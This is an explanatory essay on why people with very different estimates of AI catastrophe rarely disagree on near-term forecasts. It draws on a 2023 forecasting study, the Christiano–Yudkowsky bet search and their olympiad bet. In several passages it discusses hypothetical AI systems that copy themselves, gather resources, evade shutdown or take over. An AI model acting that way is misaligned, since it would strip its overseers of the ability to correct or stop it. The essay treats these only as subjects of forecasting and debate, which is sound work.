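# Why AI Risk Optimists and Pessimists Rarely Make Different Near-Term Predictions

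## What counts as a prediction that separates optimists from pessimists

People who study artificial intelligence put the probability that it will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction anywhere from practically zero to above 90%. Comparing each side's forecasts for the next few years with what actually happens has so far done little to settle the dispute, because people with very different estimates of the danger often make similar near-term forecasts, or differ about events that neither side thinks bear on the danger.

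In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 informed people who disagreed about AI risk debate it for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports that by the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% in one group and 20% in the other. (An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.) The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. By their own forecasts, one of the best of these questions would close about 5% of the gap.

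The case for high risk starts from the alignment problem, which is that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue its makers' goals. Pessimists add that systems with quite different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources and protection from being switched off, a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. They also expect competition to make developers careless. The less worried participants answered that many things would have to go wrong together before 2100, that killing every human is hard, and that people will probably solve the alignment problem in time. They distrusted long theoretical arguments with few real examples behind them.

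Optimists in this debate give catastrophe a low probability and pessimists give it a high one, but both terms are relative. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed estimates from people who all worry about AI: 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 10 to 20% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and over 90% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano is an optimist compared with Yudkowsky, but his own estimate of a 22% chance of an AI takeover, reproduced in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, is above the median of the more worried group in the 2023 study. (A takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, so the comparison is rough.) The institute called its two groups "skeptics" and "concerned", and some of the skeptics thought their label was a poor fit. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high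 risk." The most worried skeptic ended the study at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

### How far an observation should move anyone

Suppose an onlooker compares an optimist's account of AI with a pessimist's, and thinks the optimist's 100 times as likely to be right. Those are the prior odds. Then something happens to which both accounts had assigned a probability. The onlooker divides the pessimist's probability by the optimist's, which gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplies:

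new odds for the pessimist = old odds for the pessimist × likelihood ratio

If the pessimist had said 60% and the optimist 40%, and the event happens, the ratio is 1.5 and odds of 1 to 100 become about 1 to 67. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 40% to 60%, or two thirds, and the odds fall to 1 to 150. If both had given the event the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however dramatic the event is.

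Adding base-2 logarithms is easier to follow than multiplying a long series of ratios. The unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. A ratio of 1.5 equals 0.585 bits, and prior odds of 100 to 1 equal 6.64 bits. Twelve events in a row that each favoured the pessimist by that ratio would add up to 7.02 bits, more than enough to cancel the prior odds.

But even if the pessimist were right, only 60% of such questions would favour the pessimist, so the average gain per question is 0.6 × 0.585 − 0.4 × 0.585, or 0.117 bits. The onlooker would need about 57 questions (6.64 ÷ 0.117) to reach even odds, and about 57 more to reach 100 to 1 in the pessimist's favour.

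The number depends heavily on how far apart the forecasts are:

| Probability on each account | Likelihood ratio if the event happens | Average bits per question | Questions needed to cancel odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1.22 | 0.03 | about 230 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | 0.12 | about 57 |
| 80% and 20% | 4 | 1.2 | about 6 |
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 2.5 | about 3 |

A few sharp disagreements therefore provide more evidence than a long list of mild ones. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. If progress is faster than expected, test scores, revenue and investment are all likely to be higher than expected, so ten such questions may provide little more evidence than two or three.

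The same arithmetic shows how far apart the two groups of 2023 were. A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Moving someone from the lower figure to the higher would take evidence about 208 times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, or 7.7 bits of evidence.

All of this assumes that a single probability is a sensible way to state a belief about AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disputes this, arguing that the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance and much less from chance. It gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. A person could reasonably answer one in six when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, and four in six when asked whether a star could come up. Some of the gap between optimists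 and pessimists may arise because they are in effect answering different questions, but a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain that way.

### Whether it will happen, and what it would show

Optimists and pessimists can give different forecasts for an event whose outcome may not test their underlying views. For each candidate question, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. They used these answers and each participant's overall risk estimate to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. Three of their questions show how differently these probabilities can combine. The figures are group medians.

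| Event by 2030 | Probability of the event: skeptics / concerned | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / if no | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 10% / 80% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 21% / 21% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to the alignment problem | 5% / 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 24% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |

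Optimists and pessimists can disagree about a forecast that has no bearing on their estimates of catastrophic risk. The groups were 70 points apart on mandatory testing, but the outcome would not change either group's median estimate of the risk, even though a likelihood ratio of 8, or three bits, looks like strong evidence. A person could consistently hold the concerned group's view of the danger and the skeptics' view of American politics. If the rule passes, the concerned group will have shown better judgement about regulation. The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and the skeptics gave 10%, but more than half of each group thought the answer irrelevant to AI risk. These were ten-minute forecasts, so participants may have missed some links.

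Optimists and pessimists can agree on how likely an event is but disagree on what it would mean for AI risk. Both groups gave a 5% chance to a theoretical solution to alignment being accepted by a panel that the concerned side chose. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the event would not help an onlooker judge which group had understood AI better. It would still cut the concerned group's risk estimate to 2%, while the estimate of the skeptics, whose optimism never depended on theory, would not change. The groups also disagree about what will happen once AI surpasses humans at most cognitive work, but they give similar odds that it will. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outdo humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

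Pessimists expect disaster to come through something close to an AI that copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown. Many skeptics doubted that AI systems would develop a drive for power by default. The two groups' forecasts about such an AI therefore differ largely for the same reason as their risk estimates, and only questions like this test their views of catastrophe directly.

Even so, one result of this test would be much stronger evidence than the other. If we treat the two medians, 25% and 1%, as the forecasts of two rival accounts, finding that AI has these abilities would favour the concerned account by a likelihood ratio of 25, or 4.6 bits. Finding that it does not would favour the skeptical account by a ratio of only 1.3 (99% against 75%), or about 0.4 bits. Both groups expect the second result, so the most direct test would probably move an undecided observer only from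 even odds to about 57% for the skeptics.

People can also give the same words different meanings. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who already fears AI will picture an alarming version of the event, such as a system that defies powerful governments, while someone who does not will picture one that only technically meets the criteria. One skeptic said the three abilities might appear only in a very weak form. A positive finding would have made one participant in the concerned group slightly less worried, because it would show that the evaluators were doing their job. A question can therefore test what one pair of people disagree about without testing what another pair disagree about.

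### Adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree. They agree in advance which results would count for or against each of them, often with a neutral arbiter keeping the record. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman largely developed the method, although the researchers Latham and Locke had published a similar exercise in 1988.

In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman traced the idea to a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. Their experiments didn't change either of their minds. Kahneman would design one, get Treisman to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she tested his view in the same way, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ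 point benefit". He suggested that people reason forward from a theory to its consequences and seldom foresee the small amendment that would reconcile it with an unwelcome result, but can easily work backward to that amendment once they know the result.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) later published a protocol in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, where they tested a well-known error. People told about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, though that cannot be true. Hertwig thought the error should disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 such women fit each description and worded the "and" so that nobody could read it as "or". Kahneman expected the error to survive one of Hertwig's wordings, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Mellers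 was the arbiter.

In the first experiment, where each person also judged an unrelated filler item, the average estimate was 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for the disputed phrase, so the error persisted. Hertwig then proposed a version without fillers, and the error disappeared, with averages of 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman proposed a third version with several fillers, and the error returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8. Each follow-up supported the view of the man who proposed it, and the authors wrote that they still disagreed.

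Under their protocol, participants name the results that would change their minds, "at least to some extent", and state beforehand how they would interpret a result they do not expect. The arbiter records their answers. Everyone also agrees in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. The protocol thus separates disagreement over what will happen from disagreement over what it would mean, which AI forecasts tend to mix up. The 2023 study borrowed the method with one large change. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so in place of results the study used participants' estimates of what the risk would be if a given event happened. Participants were therefore predicting their own future beliefs, and Kahneman's experience with Treisman is a reason to doubt that people will change their minds as they say they will.

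### Why people want such tests

Such predictions can help funders choose research. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that in many cases, investigating one group's uncertainties would not persuade the other. Funding alignment theory may therefore resolve the disagreement only among people who were already worried.

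Both too little and too much concern about AI risk can lead to bad policy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares unwarranted skepticism about AI safety to the skepticism that delayed action on climate change, and warns that undue alarm could mean missed opportunities. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them, and we can't tell which from a survey. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came through a single fellowship. Some decisions may not depend on resolving the dispute. One of the skeptics of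 2023, for example, thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

Most people cannot judge the technical arguments and would like to use track records to decide whom to trust. But the evidence that some forecasters are reliably better than others comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In the best-known comparison of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions) with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days, while the dispute over AI catastrophe concerns the period up to 2100.

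## The 2021 search for bets between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several days on Discord looking for something they would forecast differently about the next few years. Both thought AI might destroy humanity, but each thought the other had badly misunderstood how AI would develop. The discussion began with Yudkowsky's running commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", an essay Christiano had published in 2018, and produced a handful of forecasts, most of which nobody could score.

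### Two accounts of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Christiano expects it to be gradual enough to show up in economic statistics. As a test, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate this prediction at length. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Even a "slow" takeoff, with output doubling in four years, would require growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

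Yudkowsky expects no such boom. He thinks growth will most likely stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds.

Christiano reasons that before anyone can build an AI of overwhelming power, someone can build a slightly worse one that is already worth a fortune. Companies will therefore build and sell it, and the profits will attract more investment. By the time AI is dangerous, many competitors will together have spent trillions of dollars, leaving few cheap improvements for a small team to find. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. At some point AI doubles the speed of the whole field's research, then doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Christiano argues that when AI takes over this work from people, it should be improving at about the pace people had already set, because an AI that could go much faster would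 have taken over earlier.

Yudkowsky rejects the first step, arguing that a system with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. Chimpanzees have most of the brain that humans have, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. A year before Bitcoin, no digital currency with nearly all of its ideas did a tenth of its business. Two nuclear piles can be almost identical, but the chain reaction will die out in one where each neutron leads to 0.999 more and grow exponentially in one where it leads to 1.001.

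Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for general usefulness, so usefulness could jump when it happened to appear. But AI developers work on usefulness directly, so he expected them to improve it steadily. Yudkowsky thought this was an argument from ignorance. In his view, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans show that a small change in design can suddenly bring a very wide range of abilities.

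They also disagree about the economy, and this was the biggest obstacle to finding bets. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption would stop even very good AI from raising output much. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it, whereas an AI capable of killing everyone would not need permission. Christiano found it improbable that every country would refuse to build the factories, robots and solar panels that AI made possible. But he learned from the first conversation that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to appear from nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even if someone might do so with a lethal one. This made bets hard to find because money had been Christiano's only general measure of whether a technology mattered.

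Neither man gave a percentage for catastrophe in these exchanges. Yudkowsky wrote repeatedly that everyone would die, even in a scenario where AI doubled the world economy first. In the second transcript, by Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano also separated the danger from takeoff speed, calling the two questions almost unrelated. AI worries him because it means creating new competitors with different goals, which people can avoid only by deliberate effort. He thinks a sudden takeoff mainly makes it more useful to prepare in advance.

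So even a conclusive result about takeoff speed would not have closed the gap between Christiano's 22% estimate for an AI takeover and Yudkowsky's estimate of over 90% for catastrophe. It would have shown which of them understood AI development better, but an onlooker would still have had to decide how much that understanding helped him predict whether everyone dies.

### Why Christiano wanted bets

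In his commentary, Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's essay persuaded the sort of people whom recent AI had caught off guard. His examples were AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, the language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano thought this was nonsense. Saying that events surprised an opponent requires some idea of what each side had predicted, and as far as Christiano could tell, Yudkowsky's view had done worse than his own for 2015 to 2020. Christiano offered to put bets about 2025 on the record.

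Christiano and Yudkowsky tried looking at past progress instead, but that didn't help. Christiano and colleagues discuss at length how far ahead of the trend DeepMind's Go programs had been. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend, and more powerful hardware accounted for at least two of those years. Christiano first put the lead at five or six years and ended the discussion at about ten, which he agreed was a lot bigger.

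Christiano still did not think Go supported Yudkowsky's view. Hardly anyone had been working seriously on Go, so a large, well-funded team could get far ahead of them. He did not expect such a gap in a technology that everyone was already spending heavily on. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had found a measure in hindsight that made the progress look predictable, and Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014. They now disagreed less about the size of the jump, but just as much about what it meant.

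In the comments under the first transcript, Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and invited Yudkowsky to choose the topic. He also listed where he expected Yudkowsky's forecasts to be worse than his own. He thought Yudkowsky would predict too many breaks in measurable trends and misjudge which trends were likely to break. He also thought Yudkowsky would be too slow to accept that nearly all AI profits would come from areas that had been almost as profitable a few years before, and that spending on AI would keep growing. Finally, he thought Yudkowsky overrated DeepMind's lead over other laboratories and had timelines that were too short.

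Some of this now looks right. Spending on AI did keep growing, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have models that rival those of Google, which owns DeepMind. But Yudkowsky never gave a number on either question, so neither outcome counts as a loss for him. The charge about timelines looks much weaker after the progress of the past two years.

Christiano proposed a workable way to keep score. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If none of them happens, that result is about 2.4 times as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's, which is a little over one bit of evidence. If exactly one happens, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two. Neither would need to make a bold prediction, but Yudkowsky would have to state his higher probabilities. Christiano suggested suitable questions, such as how many of ten quantities would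 have a year with four times as much change as any year before it.

### Straight lines until the end

Yudkowsky thought bets were hard to find because of how the two men expected events to unfold. He described his own view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that continues until it ends the world. Both men knew the research on good forecasting, so both would predict the next few years by extending current trends in a straight line. Their forecasts would differ only when those trends broke, which on Yudkowsky's account might be very close to the end of the world.

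He worked out in advance how a bet would fall through. If the time AI takes to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them had been getting shorter, Christiano would bet on the trend continuing. Yudkowsky would object that his own view predicted this trend, and that Christiano ought to be betting on a constant interval. Christiano would answer that he was as entitled as anyone to look at the data.

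Cotra suggested taking a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but doubted they could agree on what counted as a break. Developers work hard to raise their scores on known tests, so he too expected those scores to stay on trend, even as they came to mean less. He would rather have bet on people's sense of how intelligent a system was, but he admitted this would be much harder to measure. Cotra then proposed looking for questions on which Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, and Carl Shulman, another researcher in the conversation, pointed them to a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Christiano was willing to try this, though he doubted it was the most promising approach, and it didn't lead to a bet.

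Yudkowsky's other explanation was that he and Christiano focused on different subjects. He cared much less than Christiano about how much money went into a company like Intel, and had never tried to become an expert on such things. In the comments on their exchange, people differed in this way even about a single model, GPT-3. Matthew Barnett had plotted the scores of successive language models on a standard test of predicting text, and GPT-3's score was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern replied that people were shocked by what the model could do, not by its score, and that nobody had worked out beforehand which abilities would arrive at which score.

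Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern, arguing that a graph of brain size over the last million years would not have predicted when humans would land on the Moon. Christiano replied that if revenue and test scores were the wrong measures, Yudkowsky should propose others. Scores can rise smoothly while new abilities appear suddenly, so each man could see the same model release as confirming his own view.

### Who owed a forecast

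Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to write down what he expected over the next five years. If Yudkowsky disagreed with any of it, they could bet on those points. If he didn't, Christiano could still earn a reputation by being right. Yudkowsky said Dario Amodei had done this by foreseeing that simply making language models larger would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Christiano said his predictions all felt boring to him. If he published twenty of them and two surprising things happened, he didn't see how that would tell anyone whether to listen to Yudkowsky, since there would be no forecasts from Yudkowsky to compare them with. Christiano had already listed topics and thought Yudkowsky should pick one, as he said he would have done if Yudkowsky had issued him the same challenge.

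A person who thinks the future is hard to predict in detail has no detailed forecast to offer, but can reasonably bet against somebody else's. Yudkowsky came close to proposing such a bet on programming tools, in which Christiano would say how they would develop and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else but that". Christiano did not think this would work, because he would be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if the tools failed to make money. Only a big jump in their value would surprise him more, so they would have to bet on whether revenue would exceed some figure. Yudkowsky would still have had to say how likely he thought a big jump was, and at this stage he usually said only that he would not be especially surprised by one. Christiano complained that this was too vague to disagree with.

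Christiano's more serious charge was that he and Yudkowsky were not taking the same risk. He said the beliefs behind his view of advanced AI also affected his answers to ordinary near-term questions, so he would lose credibility if he forecast those badly. Yudkowsky risked nothing if his own view had no bearing on any near-term question on which they differed. Christiano could accept that their real disagreement might have no consequences anyone could observe in advance. But in that case, he said, Yudkowsky should stop claiming that past events had proved him right, and should not say in five years that the world had turned out just as he had said.

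Christiano seems to be right that Yudkowsky's theory earns no credit from AlphaGo's success, since it would have been just as consistent with AlphaGo's failure. Yudkowsky could still be right about catastrophe, because an endpoint can be easier to foresee than the path to it. But anyone who accepts his conclusion has to do so because of the arguments, since there is no record of forecasts to support it. Yudkowsky did claim such a record, saying that events had fit his views better than those of the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the speed of AI progress in 2008. That may well be true, but Christiano's expectations differed from Hanson's, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky forecast better than Christiano.

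Christiano was not sure any of this was worth the time. He said it might be best to agree to disagree, and that if so, he had been wrong to claim the high ground. He explained that he had found Yudkowsky's commentary condescending and had wanted a clear way to show it was mistaken.

### The forecasts that did emerge

OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer programs. Christiano thought it was still close to useless. His rough guess was that its revenue would quickly reach a starting level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if such tools stagnated for five years, or if they improved greatly in two and programmers adopted them everywhere. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025. By late 2025, Anthropic said that its coding assistant Claude Code alone was earning revenue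 at a rate of $1 billion a year.

Christiano was right that the tools would become steadily more useful, but he greatly underestimated how much money they would make. The two had discussed a bet in which a smooth exponential rise in income would count for Christiano and a rise with sudden jumps would count for Yudkowsky, but they never agreed on how to tell the two apart. Growth from nothing to $1 billion in months looks like a jump if you consider only the product, but much smoother if you consider its whole industry, which already had several years of growing sales.

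Christiano also predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would fall behind other companies exposed to AI, as competition reduced its very high markup. He named the chip manufacturer TSMC as the comparison. He had made a similar investment the year before and lost, as his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He was wrong again, and Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. But Yudkowsky had said he had no opposing prediction, only that people should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, so Christiano's clear mistake was not evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

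They did disagree about romantic chatbots, though neither gave a probability. Christiano would have been "pretty surprised" if these passed $1 billion a year in revenue before self-driving cars passed $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely, and he would not have been surprised to hear they already had in China. But he worried that some restricted form of self-driving might find a lightly regulated niche and bring in $10 billion anyway.

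Self-driving revenue is still well short of the mark. Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi service, was giving roughly 400,000 paid rides a week in early 2026, which at $20 a ride would come to about $400 million a year. Chatbot revenue is harder to judge than it looked in 2021, because many people now form attachments to general-purpose assistants, and somebody would have to decide how much of an ordinary subscription counts as romance. Yudkowsky was right if the count is generous, but the question may still be open if only apps sold as companions count.

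There is a similar problem with machine translation. Christiano guessed that it was worth about $100 million a year and that this figure would come closer to doubling each year than to jumping tenfold. Yudkowsky thought large jumps in the number of users were possible, but he was less sure that anyone could charge much for it. General-purpose language models now translate at no separate price, so there are no clean revenue figures to compare with Christiano's guess. Yudkowsky's doubt about charging for translation looks sound.

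Their most promising disagreement was about how much a single invention could improve AI. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing power, and that even this threshold would fall as the field grew. Yudkowsky objected that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had easily exceeded it. Christiano looked up the original paper and found gains of roughly 10 times for translation from English into French and 100 times for English into German. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view, but stood by his forecast that such large gains would become rarer. A reader who later reworked the paper's numbers got anything from no gain to more than 300 times, depending on the method. Christiano added that it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other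 AI laboratory, by a factor of ten on translation in the following year. The two men expected different answers to this question, which bore directly on how AI develops, but they did not assign probabilities to it. Google merged the two laboratories in 2023.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Later that September, Yudkowsky asked what either of them might see, some years before the final days, that would make him suspect he was living in the other's world. He answered first. The world would feel a little more like Christiano's if companies began spending over $50 billion on a single AI model, and much more like it if they spent $10 trillion. It would also feel more like Christiano's if ordinary good programmers earned $20 million a year. But Christiano himself didn't expect many programmers ever to earn even $10 million, and he thought humanity would have to face the danger from AI before anyone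 spent $10 trillion on one model.

Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would be evidence for his view. Such a proof earns no money, so Christiano's economic argument doesn't cover it, whereas Yudkowsky could easily imagine it happening while the economy carried on as usual. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a machine proof would come before the world had sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if the end was a long way off, and 40% if it came within about five years. He hardly expected 7% growth at all, so these figures are close to the chance he would give of a proof coming before such growth.

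A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, with world growth far below 7%. If the numbers are taken at face value, the result favours Yudkowsky by a ratio of between 1.2 and 2, which is at most one bit of evidence. Both men had given reasons why it may be worth less. Christiano had soon added that a proof would not surprise him much, because he could not tell where formal mathematics belonged on the scale of useful things AI might do. Yudkowsky had warned that the problem might suit existing methods unusually well, and might be solved by them while AI was still several big ideas away from general intelligence.

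### A bet that could pay only at the end

Christiano was most confident that they disagreed about economic growth. In the first conversation, he suggested betting that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before the catastrophe. He thought this very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would fit Christiano's expectations much better than his own. Christiano immediately recognized that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until the world ended.

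Early in 2022 he made the offer more precise. He gave a probability of over 25% that the world would have four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045, measured by an accounting method that both men found plausible and evidently caused by automation. Four years of 10% growth raise output by 46%, so this condition requires much less growth than the doubling in "Takeoff Speeds".

If the four years of growth come, Christiano wins the bet. If AI kills everyone first, Yudkowsky is right but cannot collect. Christiano therefore proposed conceding as soon as the end looked too close for four years of growth to happen first, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. But that rule helps Yudkowsky only if there is such a warning, and in the future he thinks most likely, output stays on its trend until everyone dies. His only other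 way to win was for 2045 to arrive with no boom and no catastrophe, but two more decades of ordinary life would also be evidence against his own view. Christiano called the terms "kind of unsatisfying". He would have given a higher probability with a later deadline, but that would have made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win.

They wanted to win credibility more than money, but credibility has the same problem. Yudkowsky conceded that there would be some "tiny utility" in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end of the world. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but thought the situation would probably be clear to everyone by then without a bet. Yudkowsky was less hopeful that people would notice.

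Expectations about takeoff speed also depended on timelines. One commenter observed that if overwhelming AI arrived within ten years, there would hardly be time for the industry to mature in the way Christiano described, or for the world economy to double. Christiano largely agreed. He had always put the probability of a fast takeoff at around 30%, and if AI came within ten years he too expected a very fast one, lasting perhaps a year and very probably more than two months. That is still slower than Yudkowsky's few seconds. But it means that the sooner powerful AI comes, the less the two accounts differ about what people would see beforehand, so a bet running to 2045 tests them best if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

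Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave a probability for the same near-term event in only one exchange, when they estimated the chance that an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

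## The mathematical olympiad bet, 2022 to 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six, who work alone on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Every answer must be a written proof, which human experts mark out of seven, so a perfect score is 42. About 8% of contestants win gold. According to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, full marks on four problems were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five were needed in the other years. The last problem of each day, problem 3 or 6, is usually the hardest, and some are very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

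### The terms

In November 2021, near the end of their search for bets, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI could win gold in at least one olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within the contestants' time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano wrote up the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win the bet if an AI met these conditions. They were betting credibility, which Christiano measured in bits.

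They borrowed most of the conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. The challenge also required developers to release the AI openly before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this was the sort of silly practical obstacle that makes a forecast false even when the technology exists, so he gave his 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

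Christiano made a second forecast, giving a chance of under 4% that an AI would solve the "hardest" problem in any of those years. To avoid arguments later, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. In those cases it would be problem 3. This forecast better reflected his belief that the most difficult and unusual problems would be very hard for machines. Yudkowsky did not give a number for it. A silver or bronze medal would not count, and Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance of one.

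### What the bet could show

On these numbers gold is twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it would give Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92% to 84%, or about 1.1, and Christiano would gain 0.13 bits. Each man could also work out what he expected to gain if his own number was right:

Yudkowsky: 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits

Christiano: 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits

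At that rate, an observer who started with odds of 100 to 1 against the man who was right would need between 130 and 160 such bets to reach even odds.

How much the bet could show also depended on probabilities that were chosen rather casually. Christiano's first figure was under 4%. He raised it within the week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. If he had stayed at 4%, a gold medal would have given Yudkowsky two bits. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for a gold, and asked him to state a higher probability in advance if so. Yudkowsky left his figure unchanged. At 32%, he would have gained two bits from a gold medal and lost 0.44 bits without one.

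Christiano first wrote in his post that anyone who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold, which amounts to one bit of evidence. Readers doubted that the result would deserve even that. One commenter thought 1.05 times as much was more accurate, since neither man seemed to have put much work into the question. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really wanted to know which of them had the better model of AI.

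Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that the result depends heavily on the year's problems. In 2015 the easiest five were two geometry problems that a program could solve by brute-force algebra, an easy combinatorics problem, and two kinds of equation that also suit machines. A specialized program might have scored 35 that year even if it was nowhere near able to solve the sixth. An AI would have four chances at a paper like that. Christiano had already raised his estimate for this reason, and said that most of his probability of gold came from the possibility of an easy year.

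Perhaps the most damaging objection was that Yudkowsky's side of the bet was not unique to him. One commenter said that most people working in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would give a probability above 16%, and another gave 30%. On the prediction site Manifold, a trader reported betting the price of a "yes" down from 58% to 40%, still far above both men's figures. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him, but he was uneasy and would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. A gold medal would count in favour of everyone who expected fast progress in mathematics, including many who did not think AI would kill them.

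### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano also wrote down in advance, as forecasters rarely do, that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI means roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. His odds would go from 1:3 to about 2:3, so he was treating gold as about twice as likely if such AI comes by 2040 as if it doesn't.

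He would also move from a 30% to a 50% chance of a hard (fast) takeoff, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Gold would suggest that the pace of AI depended more on where people put their engineering effort than on the slow, smooth improvement that comes from making models larger. He would also suspect that his error bars were too narrow in general, which would support Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict.

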